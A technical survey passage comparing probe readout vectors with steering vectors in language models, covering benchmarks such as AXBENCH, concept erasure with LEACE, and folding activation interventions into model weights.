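### Editing a readable score

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, proposed a standard test of whether a readout supports intervention. They encode an activation as a list of readable scores, change one score, and decode the list into a new activation. The model then continues the text from that activation. If the score stands for coffee, raising it should make the text mention coffee.

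Bhalla and colleagues applied this to sparse autoencoders and to two methods that score vocabulary tokens. The *logit lens* applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, and the *tuned lens* applies a learned linear map first. Neither lens came with a decoder, so they built one from a pseudo-inverse of the readout matrix. Raising one token's score therefore moves the activation along a column of the pseudo-inverse rather than along the token's readout vector. For linear probes, they added the probe's weights to the activation without using a pseudo-inverse.

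The test covered ten topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts and four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The *intervention success rate* is the share of continuations that mention the topic. Another language model rated each continuation for *coherence*, meaning grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

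Every probe classified its training and test sentences perfectly, but the probes needed much larger changes to the activations than the lenses did to reach a reasonable success rate. At intervention strengths that kept coherence within one standard deviation of normal, the success rate was about 0.5 for the logit lens and 0.6 for the tuned lens. Prompting the model to write about the topic gave a better trade-off between success and coherence than any intervention.

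This shows that perfect detection doesn't guarantee an efficient intervention, but it doesn't isolate the reason. The topics are words or short names, which suits methods with a score for every token. Mean differences computed from the same sentences as the probes also did poorly, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that both methods picked up spurious correlations. For broader concepts, such as religious language or writing in French, no activation-based method worked consistently across models. Bhalla and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders and the lenses moved activations in nearly orthogonal directions, even when both interventions succeeded. So a successful intervention is weak evidence that its direction is the only right one.

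### Detection and steering for 500 concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They trained every supervised method on 144 examples per concept, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To test steering, they had the steered models answer ordinary instructions and another model rate each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the rest.

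| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature with the highest AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection and slightly reduced the steering score. These probes were ordinary trained classifiers, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's experiments used closed-form discriminants, so weak steering isn't limited to closed-form discriminants.

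The detection task may have been too easy to show which readout is best. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so recognising typical vocabulary was nearly enough to do the task. The top readouts scored almost the same, but harder texts might separate them.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduce in the same paper, learns a single unit vector w for both uses. It scores each token by ReLU(w·h). During training, it adds w to every activation in the text, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores:

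h → h + m w, with m = (1/k) Σ ReLU(w·hᵢ) over the k highest-scoring tokens.

Training adjusts w so that the model, with this addition, assigns high probability to responses that express the concept. A penalty pushes the other tokens' scores towards zero. The same vector w therefore determines both the size and the direction of the addition.

ReFT-r1 is the best evidence in the benchmark for the strong claim. Its detection doesn't differ significantly from that of the best methods, and it steers better than every other method that adds a single vector. This is compatible with the theory of the Fisher discriminant, because many vectors can detect a concept almost as well as the best one, and some of them may also steer well. The regularised vectors in the earlier two-dimensional example were compromises of this kind, and thousands of dimensions allow many more.

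It is harder to tell whether the compromise weakens steering. The natural comparison is with a single vector trained only for steering, but the one in AXBENCH scored just 0.026, apparently because it was hard to use at all. LoReFT, a more flexible intervention trained only for steering, reached 0.741. ReFT-r1 was also less impressive at the later layer of the larger model, with an AUROC of 0.869 and a steering score of 0.401. Researchers can't get its vector just by training a probe, because training ReFT-r1 requires gradients through the model.

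### Comparing directions at equal side effect

A vector can appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at the same KL divergence on neutral text. For a small displacement v, the change in the behaviour of interest is approximately g·v, where g is its gradient, and the divergence is approximately ½vᵀFv. The matrix F describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction. The effect for a given side effect is then proportional to

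g·v / √(vᵀFv).

This ratio has the same form as the separation d′ of a readout, so it is largest at v = F⁻¹g, just as the best readout is w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. The two vectors point the same way only if the later layers, which determine F and g, happen to match the statistics of the activations, which determine Σ and Δμ.

Sadeghi and Becker measured readout and steering only along the regularised family w_λ, rather than searching all directions for the optimum. This family runs from a covariance-corrected discriminant at small λ to the mean difference at large λ. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle. They studied two concepts, truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood margin between the true answer and the best false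 one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was". They interpolated every effect to a divergence of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept.

In all six combinations of model and concept, readout worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best readout direction steered about as well as the mean difference, but a direction between the two steered better than either.

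The sentiment result depended on the texts. The probe had used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. In a control experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. The last two columns below show the effect of the best intermediate direction as a multiple of the mean difference's effect, measured on data not used to choose the direction.

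| Concept and model | Best readout, matched texts | Best steering, matched texts | Intermediate direction, original texts | Intermediate direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 100τ to 316τ | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ to 3τ | 100τ | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 3τ to 10τ | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 32τ | 100τ to 316τ | 1.31 | 1.03 |
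| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ to 10τ | 32τ to 316τ | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 3τ | 10τ to mean difference | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The best λ for steering is still larger than the best λ for readout in every row, but the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment mostly disappears. The 1.87 for Gemma arises mainly because the mean difference became much weaker after an instruction was removed from the prompt. In that case, even the direction at λ = τ steered 1.3 times as well as the mean difference. The robust result is that the two optima differ and that the mean difference isn't always the better choice for steering.

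They also repeated the original comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction lay at the best readout direction or beyond it, towards the mean difference. This criterion would also count a tie, so the result is better evidence of the order of the optima than of the distance between them.

Much of the pattern follows if only the component of a push along Δμ affects the behaviour. At λ = τ, the cosine between the direction and Δμ is only 0.25 to 0.46, and a push along the direction can be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along Δμ before it exceeds the permitted side effect. For truthfulness in Qwen, this approximation predicts 33 per cent of the mean difference's effect, and the measured value was 25 per cent. Across all directions, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 to 1.00. The approximation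 underestimates the effects in Gemma, where the mean difference has a large component that contributes to neither readout nor steering.

This is the most careful of the direct comparisons because the budget is equal, though the budget is small and covers only the next token of neutral sentences. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond at budgets from a quarter to four times the original. A larger margin for the true answer may not change the answer the model gives, and trained probes might behave differently from the closed-form family. AXBENCH partly addresses the question about trained probes. It also appeared at a major machine-learning conference, while Sadeghi and Becker's paper is a recent preprint. Both studies used models of at most 12 billion parameters.

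### Carrying each vector to another model

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. They fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, and another map N in the opposite direction. A write vector v from A becomes Mv in B, and a readout vector w becomes Nᵀw. These are the transformation rules for a change of coordinates, except that N only approximates the inverse of M.

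The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of 12 cases. This comparison is rough because an AUROC close to its maximum can hide a considerable loss. On the d′ scale, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, a larger share than the mean differences kept in 9 of 12 cases. The 12 cases come from only three models, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so they may account for part of the steering loss. Nine of the cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

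### Information that is readable but has no effect

Steering with a probe can fail because the probe's vector is the wrong one for changing the variable, or because later layers don't use that variable in the task at hand. In the second case, a better vector wouldn't help.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined this question in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training and on four kinds of task. Logistic probes read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 after 1,000 training steps. The models' own answer scores took much longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the AUROC of these scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909, passing 0.9 only at the last stage.

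Adding the probe's unit vector to the activations rarely changed the answers more than random vectors of the same length did. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random vectors' effects. Of the five exceptions, four had the wrong sign, all early in training, and one had the right sign. If the random effects are roughly normal, about two of the 48 combinations would fall outside this range by chance, though Xun treats the early reversals as a pattern.

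The late stages of training are more informative than the early ones, because after 1,000 steps the model may not use the variable yet. By the end, the largest model's output does reflect the variable, but pushing along the probe still has no measurable effect. This suggests that the vector is the problem, but Xun didn't run the obvious check of steering with the mean difference. The measurement was also imprecise for large models. The largest effect anywhere was 0.016, while the typical random effect in the two largest models was about 0.03. Xun also reports that at the end of training the effect never exceeded 0.11 per cent of the activation's typical size along the probe. This percentage has no natural meaning, because it divides a change in answer scores by a length in activation space. Xun fixed the analysis in advance, but the study is a single-author preprint, and its replication on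 another model family was weak by the study's own criteria.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, give an example in which even the mean difference failed as an intervention. People take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still open or has been settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a mean difference between descriptions of open and settled outcomes correctly separated new descriptions, but adding it to the activations didn't reliably change the model's bets. The median change was zero at every strength, and reversing the vector didn't reverse the small average change. The same kind of vector slightly changed the model's answers when it was asked whether an outcome had been settled. At strengths of −100, 0 and +100, the share of "settled" answers was 12.0, 14.0 and 19.8 per cent. Walsh and Barkett treat this second result only as a diagnostic, because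 some of the prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, it suggests that the model represents the distinction but doesn't use it much when betting.

A third study offers better evidence that the choice of vector matters, because one of its vectors did work. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from the developer, in the system prompt, and from the user. For example, the developer might ask for JSON and the user for plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. The best readout, a Fisher discriminant with very light regularisation, predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 92 per cent for logistic regression and 81 per cent for the mean difference. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which side gave which instruction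 reached 80 per cent.

They steered Llama on four conflicts and counted only well-formed responses. This filter matters because one setting appeared to raise compliance to 27.6 per cent even though 98.3 per cent of its outputs were repetition loops.

| Vector added to the activations | Responses that follow the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Fisher discriminant | 15.6% |
| Logistic probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 11% to 26% |
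| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four logistic probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The best separator hardly steered at all, but this doesn't show that readout vectors can't steer, because the successful vector is itself an average of readout vectors. Averaging presumably cancels features specific to one conflict and keeps what the conflicts share. The discriminant's penalty was 10⁻⁶, far below even the τ of about 0.01 that Sadeghi and Becker measured in a LLaMA model, so noise in the estimated covariance may have strongly affected the discriminant. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report no steering with the mean difference, and the test covers one model. Even the best steering vector failed completely in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction.

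### Whether the vector represents the intended concept

All of these comparisons assume that the labels define the concept that the vector represents. Yu, Li and colleagues dispute this for concepts like correctness and safety in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026). A model can usually express one answer in many ways. The paper calls the set of all continuations that give the same answer its *answer basin*, and the total probability of those continuations the basin's *mass*. It hypothesizes that vectors fitted to correctness mostly track this mass. Models often assign more probability to correct answers, so correctness and mass are easy to confuse.

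To separate correctness from the model's preference, Yu and colleagues trained two sets of probes to score correct answers above wrong ones. One set was trained on pairs where the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and the other on pairs where it strongly preferred the wrong one. The researchers then used both sets to choose answers to the same new questions. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first set did better than choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, and the second set did worse. The researchers also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to recognise which one the model preferred. For Qwen2.5-7B on school science questions, these probes chose the correct answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the log-probability baseline.

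The reversal is partly a result of the experiment's design. If the correct answer is always the less likely one during training, a probe can succeed by detecting low probability. The reversal shows that answer mass is easy to read and that a probe trained to detect correctness can track answer mass instead, but the model could still represent correctness separately.

The steering experiment is harder to explain away because the vector stays the same. In Gemma-3-4B, Yu and colleagues added the average difference in activations between correct and wrong answers. This strengthened the model's preference for whichever answer it already favoured, even when that answer was wrong. The effect resembles multiplying the log odds between two answers by a constant. If the constant is 1.2, a correct answer that starts at probability 0.7 rises to about 0.73, while one that starts at 0.3 falls to about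 0.27.

On this account, a correctness probe can do well on average and still steer the model the wrong way on the questions where correction is most needed. Changing coordinates couldn't fix that, because the readout and write vectors might match perfectly and still represent the model's preference instead of correctness. The steering evidence covers only one model with 4 billion parameters and two datasets, but other studies could easily check for this problem by reporting the effect separately for questions on which the model initially prefers the right answer and those on which it prefers the wrong one.

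### Where one construction supports both uses

Recursive feature machines also produce vectors that researchers use both to monitor and to steer. The method fits a non-linear predictor f of the concept and computes

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ,

which is large in directions to which the predictor is sensitive. It then uses M to redefine distances between activations, refits the predictor and repeats. The leading eigenvector of M is the concept vector. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that such vectors could steer language models towards hundreds of concepts. Detectors built from them recognised hallucinations and toxic text more accurately than language models that judged the text directly.

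The intervention succeeds even though M comes entirely from a detector. If f were linear, f(h) = w·h, M would be wwᵀ and the concept vector would be the readout vector w. With strong regularisation, w points nearly along the mean difference, so it can also be a good write vector. The detectors also combine scores from several layers, so the result is better evidence for a shared set of vectors than for a single vector that is best at both readout and intervention.

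A theoretical argument links readout to steering in models that control robots. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider a physical quantity, such as an object's height, after the robot has carried out a planned movement u. They summarise u by its *signature* S(u), a list of integrals describing the path of the robot's actions. They prove that there is a representation λ(x) of the current state x from which a linear readout can predict the future quantity to any desired accuracy, with weights that depend linearly on S(u). For a fixed state, the quantity therefore has the form c(x)·S(u).

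The steering argument assumes that the model chooses u with a probability proportional to exp(λ·S(u)), up to a factor that doesn't depend on λ. In this simplified form, adding αc(x) to λ changes the expected quantity at the rate

d/dα E[c(x)·S(u)] = Var(c(x)·S(u)) ≥ 0.

The vector used to read the quantity from the signature also raises the quantity's expected value when added to the representation. But this guarantees only the sign of the effect, and other vectors might raise the quantity with fewer side effects, as dual steering does in Park and colleagues' softmax geometry.

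The theorem shows that a suitable representation exists, but it doesn't show that a trained model learns it. Jeong and colleagues so also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained robot model, and report that linear probing and linear steering were competitive with much more flexible non-linear methods. Their steering vector c(x) generally depends on the state of the robot and its surroundings, because the same change in action can have different consequences in different situations. A researcher can recompute this vector at every step as the model runs, but can't store it in a weight matrix as one fixed displacement.

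## Turning an activation intervention into a weight change

Editing a model's parameters can reproduce some steering interventions exactly. An ordinary run of the edited model then produces the steered activations, with no extra code or computation. Researchers call this *folding* the intervention into the weights.

### Adding a constant vector

An attention or feed-forward layer adds Wz + b to the stream, where W is the layer's last matrix, z is its internal activation, and b is its *bias*, a vector that is the same for every input. Replacing b with b + αv adds αv to the stream after that layer, so every later layer receives exactly what it would have received under steering.

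A constant steering vector can be written as a change to a layer's parameters if the layer has a bias. Without a bias, z = 0 always gives zero, so no choice of W can add the same nonzero vector for every z. Two 2026 papers therefore reach seemingly opposite conclusions, each correct for the layers it describes. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give every layer a bias and treat a steering vector as a change to it, which lets them write steering and fine-tuning as special cases of one formula, (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb). In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write a layer's contribution as Wz alone and say that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights".

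Among real models, GPT-2 has biases in these layers and the Llama models don't. An engineer can add a bias to a Llama layer, but this changes the architecture slightly, and the software that runs the model has to support it.

The one exception for models without biases is at the start of the residual stream, where v can be added by adding it to the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This works even if the model uses the same matrix as its unembedding, because every token's score then changes by the same amount, v·h, which doesn't affect the softmax output. However, most steering happens at middle layers.

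### Multiplying by a matrix

Now suppose the intervention multiplies the stream by a matrix P. An example is P = I − ddᵀ, which removes the component along a unit vector d, say for formality. Since the stream is a sum of the embedding e and the layer outputs o₁, o₂ and so on,

P(e + o₁ + o₂ + …) = Pe + Po₁ + Po₂ + …

Each output written to the stream is Wz for some matrix W, and P(Wz) = (PW)z, so the edit replaces every such W with PW and every bias b in the same layers with Pb. The edit must include the embedding, or the component that the embedding writes will stay in the stream.

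This edit matches an intervention that applies P after every write if P is a projection, meaning that applying it twice is the same as applying it once. With other maps, the effect of repeated applications compounds. For example, a researcher might amplify formality by 10 per cent with P = I + 0.1ddᵀ. Applying P to the stream 32 times during a run multiplies the embedding's component along d by 1.1³², or about 21, whereas the edit multiplies each contribution by 1.1 only once. To match the edit at run time, the researcher would have to apply P to each layer's output before adding it to the stream.

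Glass and colleagues used folded amplification to shorten answers, with a separate strength for each layer. In preliminary tests, doubling the component in every layer had produced degenerate text. They tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that invite long explanations, each followed by an instruction to be brief. Average answer length fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Further training can partly restore the old behaviour. They note that amplification can only strengthen a concept already present, whereas adding a constant vector can also introduce one.

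### Where exactness fails

The same weights process every token, so an intervention on only some tokens, such as those that a probe flags, has no exact equivalent as a weight change.

Restricting an intervention to one layer is harmless if the intervention adds a constant vector, but not if it applies a matrix. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, point out that the residual connection carries everything written earlier past the chosen layer, and this connection has no matrix to edit. Editing the matrices that wrote this earlier content would also change the input to the layers in between.

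The rules for changing coordinates partly solve this problem. To reproduce the effect of multiplying the stream by P at a chosen layer, a researcher can leave the stream as it is and replace every later reading matrix W with WP and every later writing matrix W with P⁻¹W. The rest of the network then behaves as if the stream had been multiplied by P, except that the normaliser still uses the length of the original activation. The conversion is therefore exact for a rotation, which preserves length, if the normaliser's gains are first folded into the reading matrices. It is not exact for a stretch, and it is impossible for a projection, because a projection has no inverse.

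An intervention on a single layer's own input or output is easier to turn into a weight change. If the intervention matrix M acts on the output of a weight matrix W, the new weight matrix is MW. If M acts on the input of W, after normalisation, the new weight matrix is WM.

Some architectures, including Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Folding P into W then changes the amount the normaliser divides by. Suppose a layer produces (3, 4) and we want to remove the first coordinate of its contribution to the stream. RMSNorm would turn the original output into (0.85, 1.13), so the desired contribution is (0, 1.13). The edited matrix instead produces (0, 4), which RMSNorm turns into (0, 1.41). The second coordinate is now 25 per cent too large, and the size of this error varies from input to input. The gains applied after normalisation also rescale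 each coordinate, so for most directions, the vector to remove from the layer's output differs from the one to remove from the stream.

### Erasing a concept with both vectors

Removing a concept from an activation shows why a weight edit may need both a readout vector and a write vector. Projecting out the readout vector w silences one probe, but a newly trained probe may still find the concept. A standard solution is *least-squares concept erasure*, or LEACE, from Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. For a concept with two classes, it amounts to

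h → h − Δμ · w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ),

where μ is the overall average activation, Δμ is the mean difference and w is the Fisher discriminant. The readout vector measures how far the activation is from average on the concept, and the write vector then subtracts that amount. Apart from a constant, the map is multiplication by

M = I − Δμwᵀ / (w·Δμ).

In the earlier two-dimensional example, Δμ = (2, 1) and w = (0.5, 1), so w·Δμ = 2 and

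M = [[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]].

The first row gives 0.5 · 2 − 1 · 1 = 0 for Δμ, and the second gives −0.25 · 2 + 0.5 · 1 = 0, so the difference between the class averages becomes zero. The old probe also gives every input the same score, because wᵀM = 0.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the same map in three steps: whiten the activations, project out one direction, and undo the whitening. An ordinary projection is enough after whitening because the readout vector and the mean difference then coincide, whereas in the stored coordinates the result depends on which vectors the projection uses. The table compares four ways of erasing the concept in the example, assuming Gaussian classes of equal size.

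| Erasure | Remaining mean difference | Best AUROC of a new linear readout | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out w | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| Project out Δμ | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4.65 |
| LEACE, with both vectors | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| Subtract the class difference, using the true label | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Projecting out w does not erase the concept, though it changes the activations less than LEACE does. Projecting out Δμ erases it but changes the activations more than necessary, because the score Δμ·h is noisier than w·h.

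The last row is a variant that uses the true label of each input. It subtracts half of Δμ from the activation for a favourable review and adds half for an unfavourable one. It doesn't need a readout vector, so it avoids the changes caused by noise in the score. But it can't be folded into the weights, because the label isn't part of the model's input.

Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE is the eraser with the smallest average squared change to activations, whichever inner product is used to measure it. If a fixed matrix F described how sensitive the output is to each direction, LEACE would also minimize the average of ½vᵀFv, which approximates the KL divergence caused by a change v. In a real model F varies with the activation, so this is only a rough argument that LEACE has small side effects.

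### What erasure guarantees

After LEACE, both classes have the same average activation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses an equivalent condition, that the edited activation has zero covariance with the label. As a result, no linear readout trained with a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, can do better than one that ignores the activation. This property is called *linear guardedness*.

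The guarantee applies to expected loss, so it doesn't cover every measure of accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* mentions AUROC as an exception. Suppose every unfavourable review scores 0, while three quarters of favourable reviews score 1 and the rest score −3. Both classes average 0, but a random favourable review outscores a random unfavourable one 75 per cent of the time, so the AUROC is 0.75.

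The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. If favourable reviews score higher than unfavourable ones for films but lower for books, the differences can cancel overall, but a probe trained only on film reviews could still detect sentiment.

Non-linear readouts are a bigger limitation, because they can distinguish two classes that have the same average but different covariances. *MANCE* (2026) names two methods, IGBP and Obliviator, that also remove non-linear information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested erased representations of short biographies with three kinds of non-linear probe. The probes predicted gender with 54.3 to 56.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.7 per cent for always guessing the majority. Probes for the person's profession still reached 73 to 75 per cent. However, a non-linear eraser can't be folded into a matrix, and Obliviator's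 output may not even have the same number of dimensions as the original activation.

LEACE also does not guarantee that other concepts are preserved. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) works out the trade-off for two unit vectors u and v with dot product ρ. Projecting out v shortens u to length √(1 − ρ²). Another linear map can remove v and leave u unchanged, but it must stretch some direction by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99, which would greatly amplify noise. SPLINCE maintains linear guardedness while preserving the covariance between the activations and the labels of a chosen task.

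LEACE folds exactly into one layer's output or input, with the constant going into a bias. In a model without biases, leaving out the constant still equalises the class averages but shifts the overall average. Folding M into every matrix that writes to the stream is a different intervention because it changes the inputs of earlier layers. The activations then no longer have the averages and covariance for which the researcher computed M. The old readout vector w would still give a constant score, but a new probe might detect the concept again. Anyone who folds an eraser into a whole model therefore needs to test it again on new activations.

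### Quadratic readouts

A linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so following its gradient means adding a constant vector. A non-linear probe can adapt the direction to each input, but this usually requires extra computation during the run. Zhu and Khalili found a useful exception. Their probe is quadratic,

f(x) = xᵀQx + q·x + c,

where Q is a symmetric matrix, and x is an activation at some point in the model. Its gradient is 2Qx + q. A step of size α along the gradient therefore gives

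x → (I + 2αQ)x + αq,

which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If a layer produces x = Wz + b, the folded parameters are

W_new = (I + 2αQ)W and b_new = (I + 2αQ)b + αq.

The constant term again requires a bias. Zhu and Khalili also prove that no other smooth score has this property. A gradient step is affine only if the gradient is affine, so the second derivatives must be constant and the score at most quadratic.

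Their result limits which scores have gradient steps that fold into the weights, but other interventions can fold too. The LEACE matrix in the example folds equally well, although it is not symmetric like I + 2αQ. The difference comes from the inner product. A gradient is a readout vector, and Zhu and Khalili add it to the activation without converting it. If we first multiply the gradient by the covariance Σ to convert it, LEACE is also a gradient step, of size one, on the score −(w·(h − μ))²/(2w·Δμ), because Σw = Δμ.

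The quadratic probe helps when the two classes have different covariances. For Gaussian classes, the gradient is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x),

a pull towards the average with the concept and a push away from the average without it. In one dimension, suppose favourable reviews have mean 1 and variance 1, and unfavourable reviews have mean 0 and variance 4. The gradient is then 1 − 0.75x. It pushes an activation at 0 upwards with strength 1, but pulls an activation at 3 back with strength 1.25. A constant vector would push both in the same direction, taking the second one even further from the favourable reviews. If the covariances are equal, the gradient is simply the Fisher discriminant, which was a weak steering vector for truthfulness in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

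Activations in a model like Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so a full matrix Q would have almost 17 million entries. Zhu and Khalili therefore restrict Q to a low rank. They tested a rank-one version by steering the output of one attention head in Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were true and informative. The last column shows the product of the two rates, which penalises evasive answers.

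| Direction of the step | True answers | True rate × informative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 41.6% | 20.4% |
| Quadratic probe, averaged over inputs | 38.6% | 13.5% |
| Mean difference | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Linear probe | 38.1% | 13.3% |

The second row uses the same trained probe but replaces its direction for each input with the average direction over the training inputs. This removes most of the advantage, which is good evidence that adapting the direction to the input matters.

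The comparison with the mean difference is less clear, because Zhu and Khalili chose each method's strength to maximise its score on a multiple-choice version of the questions, not to equalise side effects. The quadratic method's prediction loss on ordinary text was 2.41, compared with 2.17 for the mean difference, so some of its gain may come from a stronger intervention. The result for Gemma-3-12B is more convincing, because the quadratic method produced more true answers than the mean difference (42.2 per cent compared with 37.2 per cent) with a lower KL divergence (0.025 compared with 0.111).

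### Editing individual components

Folding reproduces an intervention without asking which parts of the model are responsible for the behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a steering vector to decide which components to edit and by how much. A component is either the output matrix of one attention head or the output weights of one feed-forward neuron. For each layer, they compute a mean difference v between the outputs on text with and without the behaviour. Each component W then receives the rank-one edit

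ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ, with v̂ = v/‖v‖ and k̂ = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖.

Here v̂ is the edit's write vector and k̂ is its readout vector. Sun and colleagues derive v̂ by requiring the edit to change the output only along v. They derive k̂ by maximizing the correlation between that change and the component's existing score, v·(Wz).

Substituting k̂ gives a simpler form:

W + ΔW = (I + c v̂v̂ᵀ)W, with c = λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖.

This is the amplification map that Glass and colleagues fold into whole layers, but with a separate strength for each component. The same vector v̂ reads the component's output and writes the correction, as in the strong claim. The derivation doesn't show that v̂ is the best readout, because it assumes that v·(Wz) measures the behaviour. For detecting the behaviour in the output, the Fisher discriminant w would separate the classes better, and using it would make the edit a multiple of v̂wᵀW, the same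 form as LEACE's edit.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

Here ρ controls the total amount of editing and α controls how many components are left unedited. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.2, a component with g = 0.6 gets λ = 0.5, one with g = −0.4 gets λ = −0.25, and one with g = 0.1 isn't edited. A positive λ amplifies a component that usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative λ weakens one that usually pushes against it. Either way, the component's average output moves towards v. The edits therefore have some of the effect of a constant steering vector without a bias, but the size of their effect varies with the input.

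Sun and colleagues compared the edits with three steering methods at matched accuracy on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and common sense. They report that the edits outperformed the strongest steering method by an average of 9.8 per cent for truthfulness and 12.2 per cent for shortening the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The best edits for truthfulness were concentrated in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers.

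These results suggest that choosing components helps, but the comparison is not entirely even. The edits had three tuning parameters, and two of the steering methods acted at a single layer, which is a disadvantage if the behaviour depends on many layers. Benchmark accuracy is also a coarser measure of side effects than KL divergence. One of the two models in the truthfulness test, Gemma 2, normalises layer outputs, so the derivation holds only approximately for it.

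### Small weight changes as activation shifts

For weight changes that don't come from a steering vector, the relation is only approximate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyse the feed-forward layer of most current models, which computes

W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Steering the input by Δh changes the two inner terms by W_gΔh and W_uΔh, while fine-tuning changes them by (ΔW_g)h and (ΔW_u)h. To first order, both changes pass through the rest of the layer in the same way, but fine-tuning also adds the term (ΔW_d)m. Adila and colleagues conclude that steering should act after the layer, where it can supply this extra term.

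A linear shift Δh = Ah always has an exact equivalent in the weights, ΔW_g = W_gA and ΔW_u = W_uA. But an arbitrary weight update usually has no matching Δh, because W_g and W_u have many more rows than h has dimensions, so a single shift in h can't reproduce independent changes to all the rows.

Steering after the residual connection also has a limitation. If h is the stream and F(h) is what the layer adds, a linear intervention multiplies the sum h + F(h), while fine-tuning the output matrix changes only F(h). Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a single number x and F(x) = max(x, 0). Fine-tuning can write F(x) exactly into a second, unused coordinate. Steering can only write a multiple of x + F(x), which is 4 at x = 2 and −2 at x = −2, so no multiple gives the correct values of 2 and 0. But steering can rescale x itself, which fine-tuning this layer's output matrix can't do.

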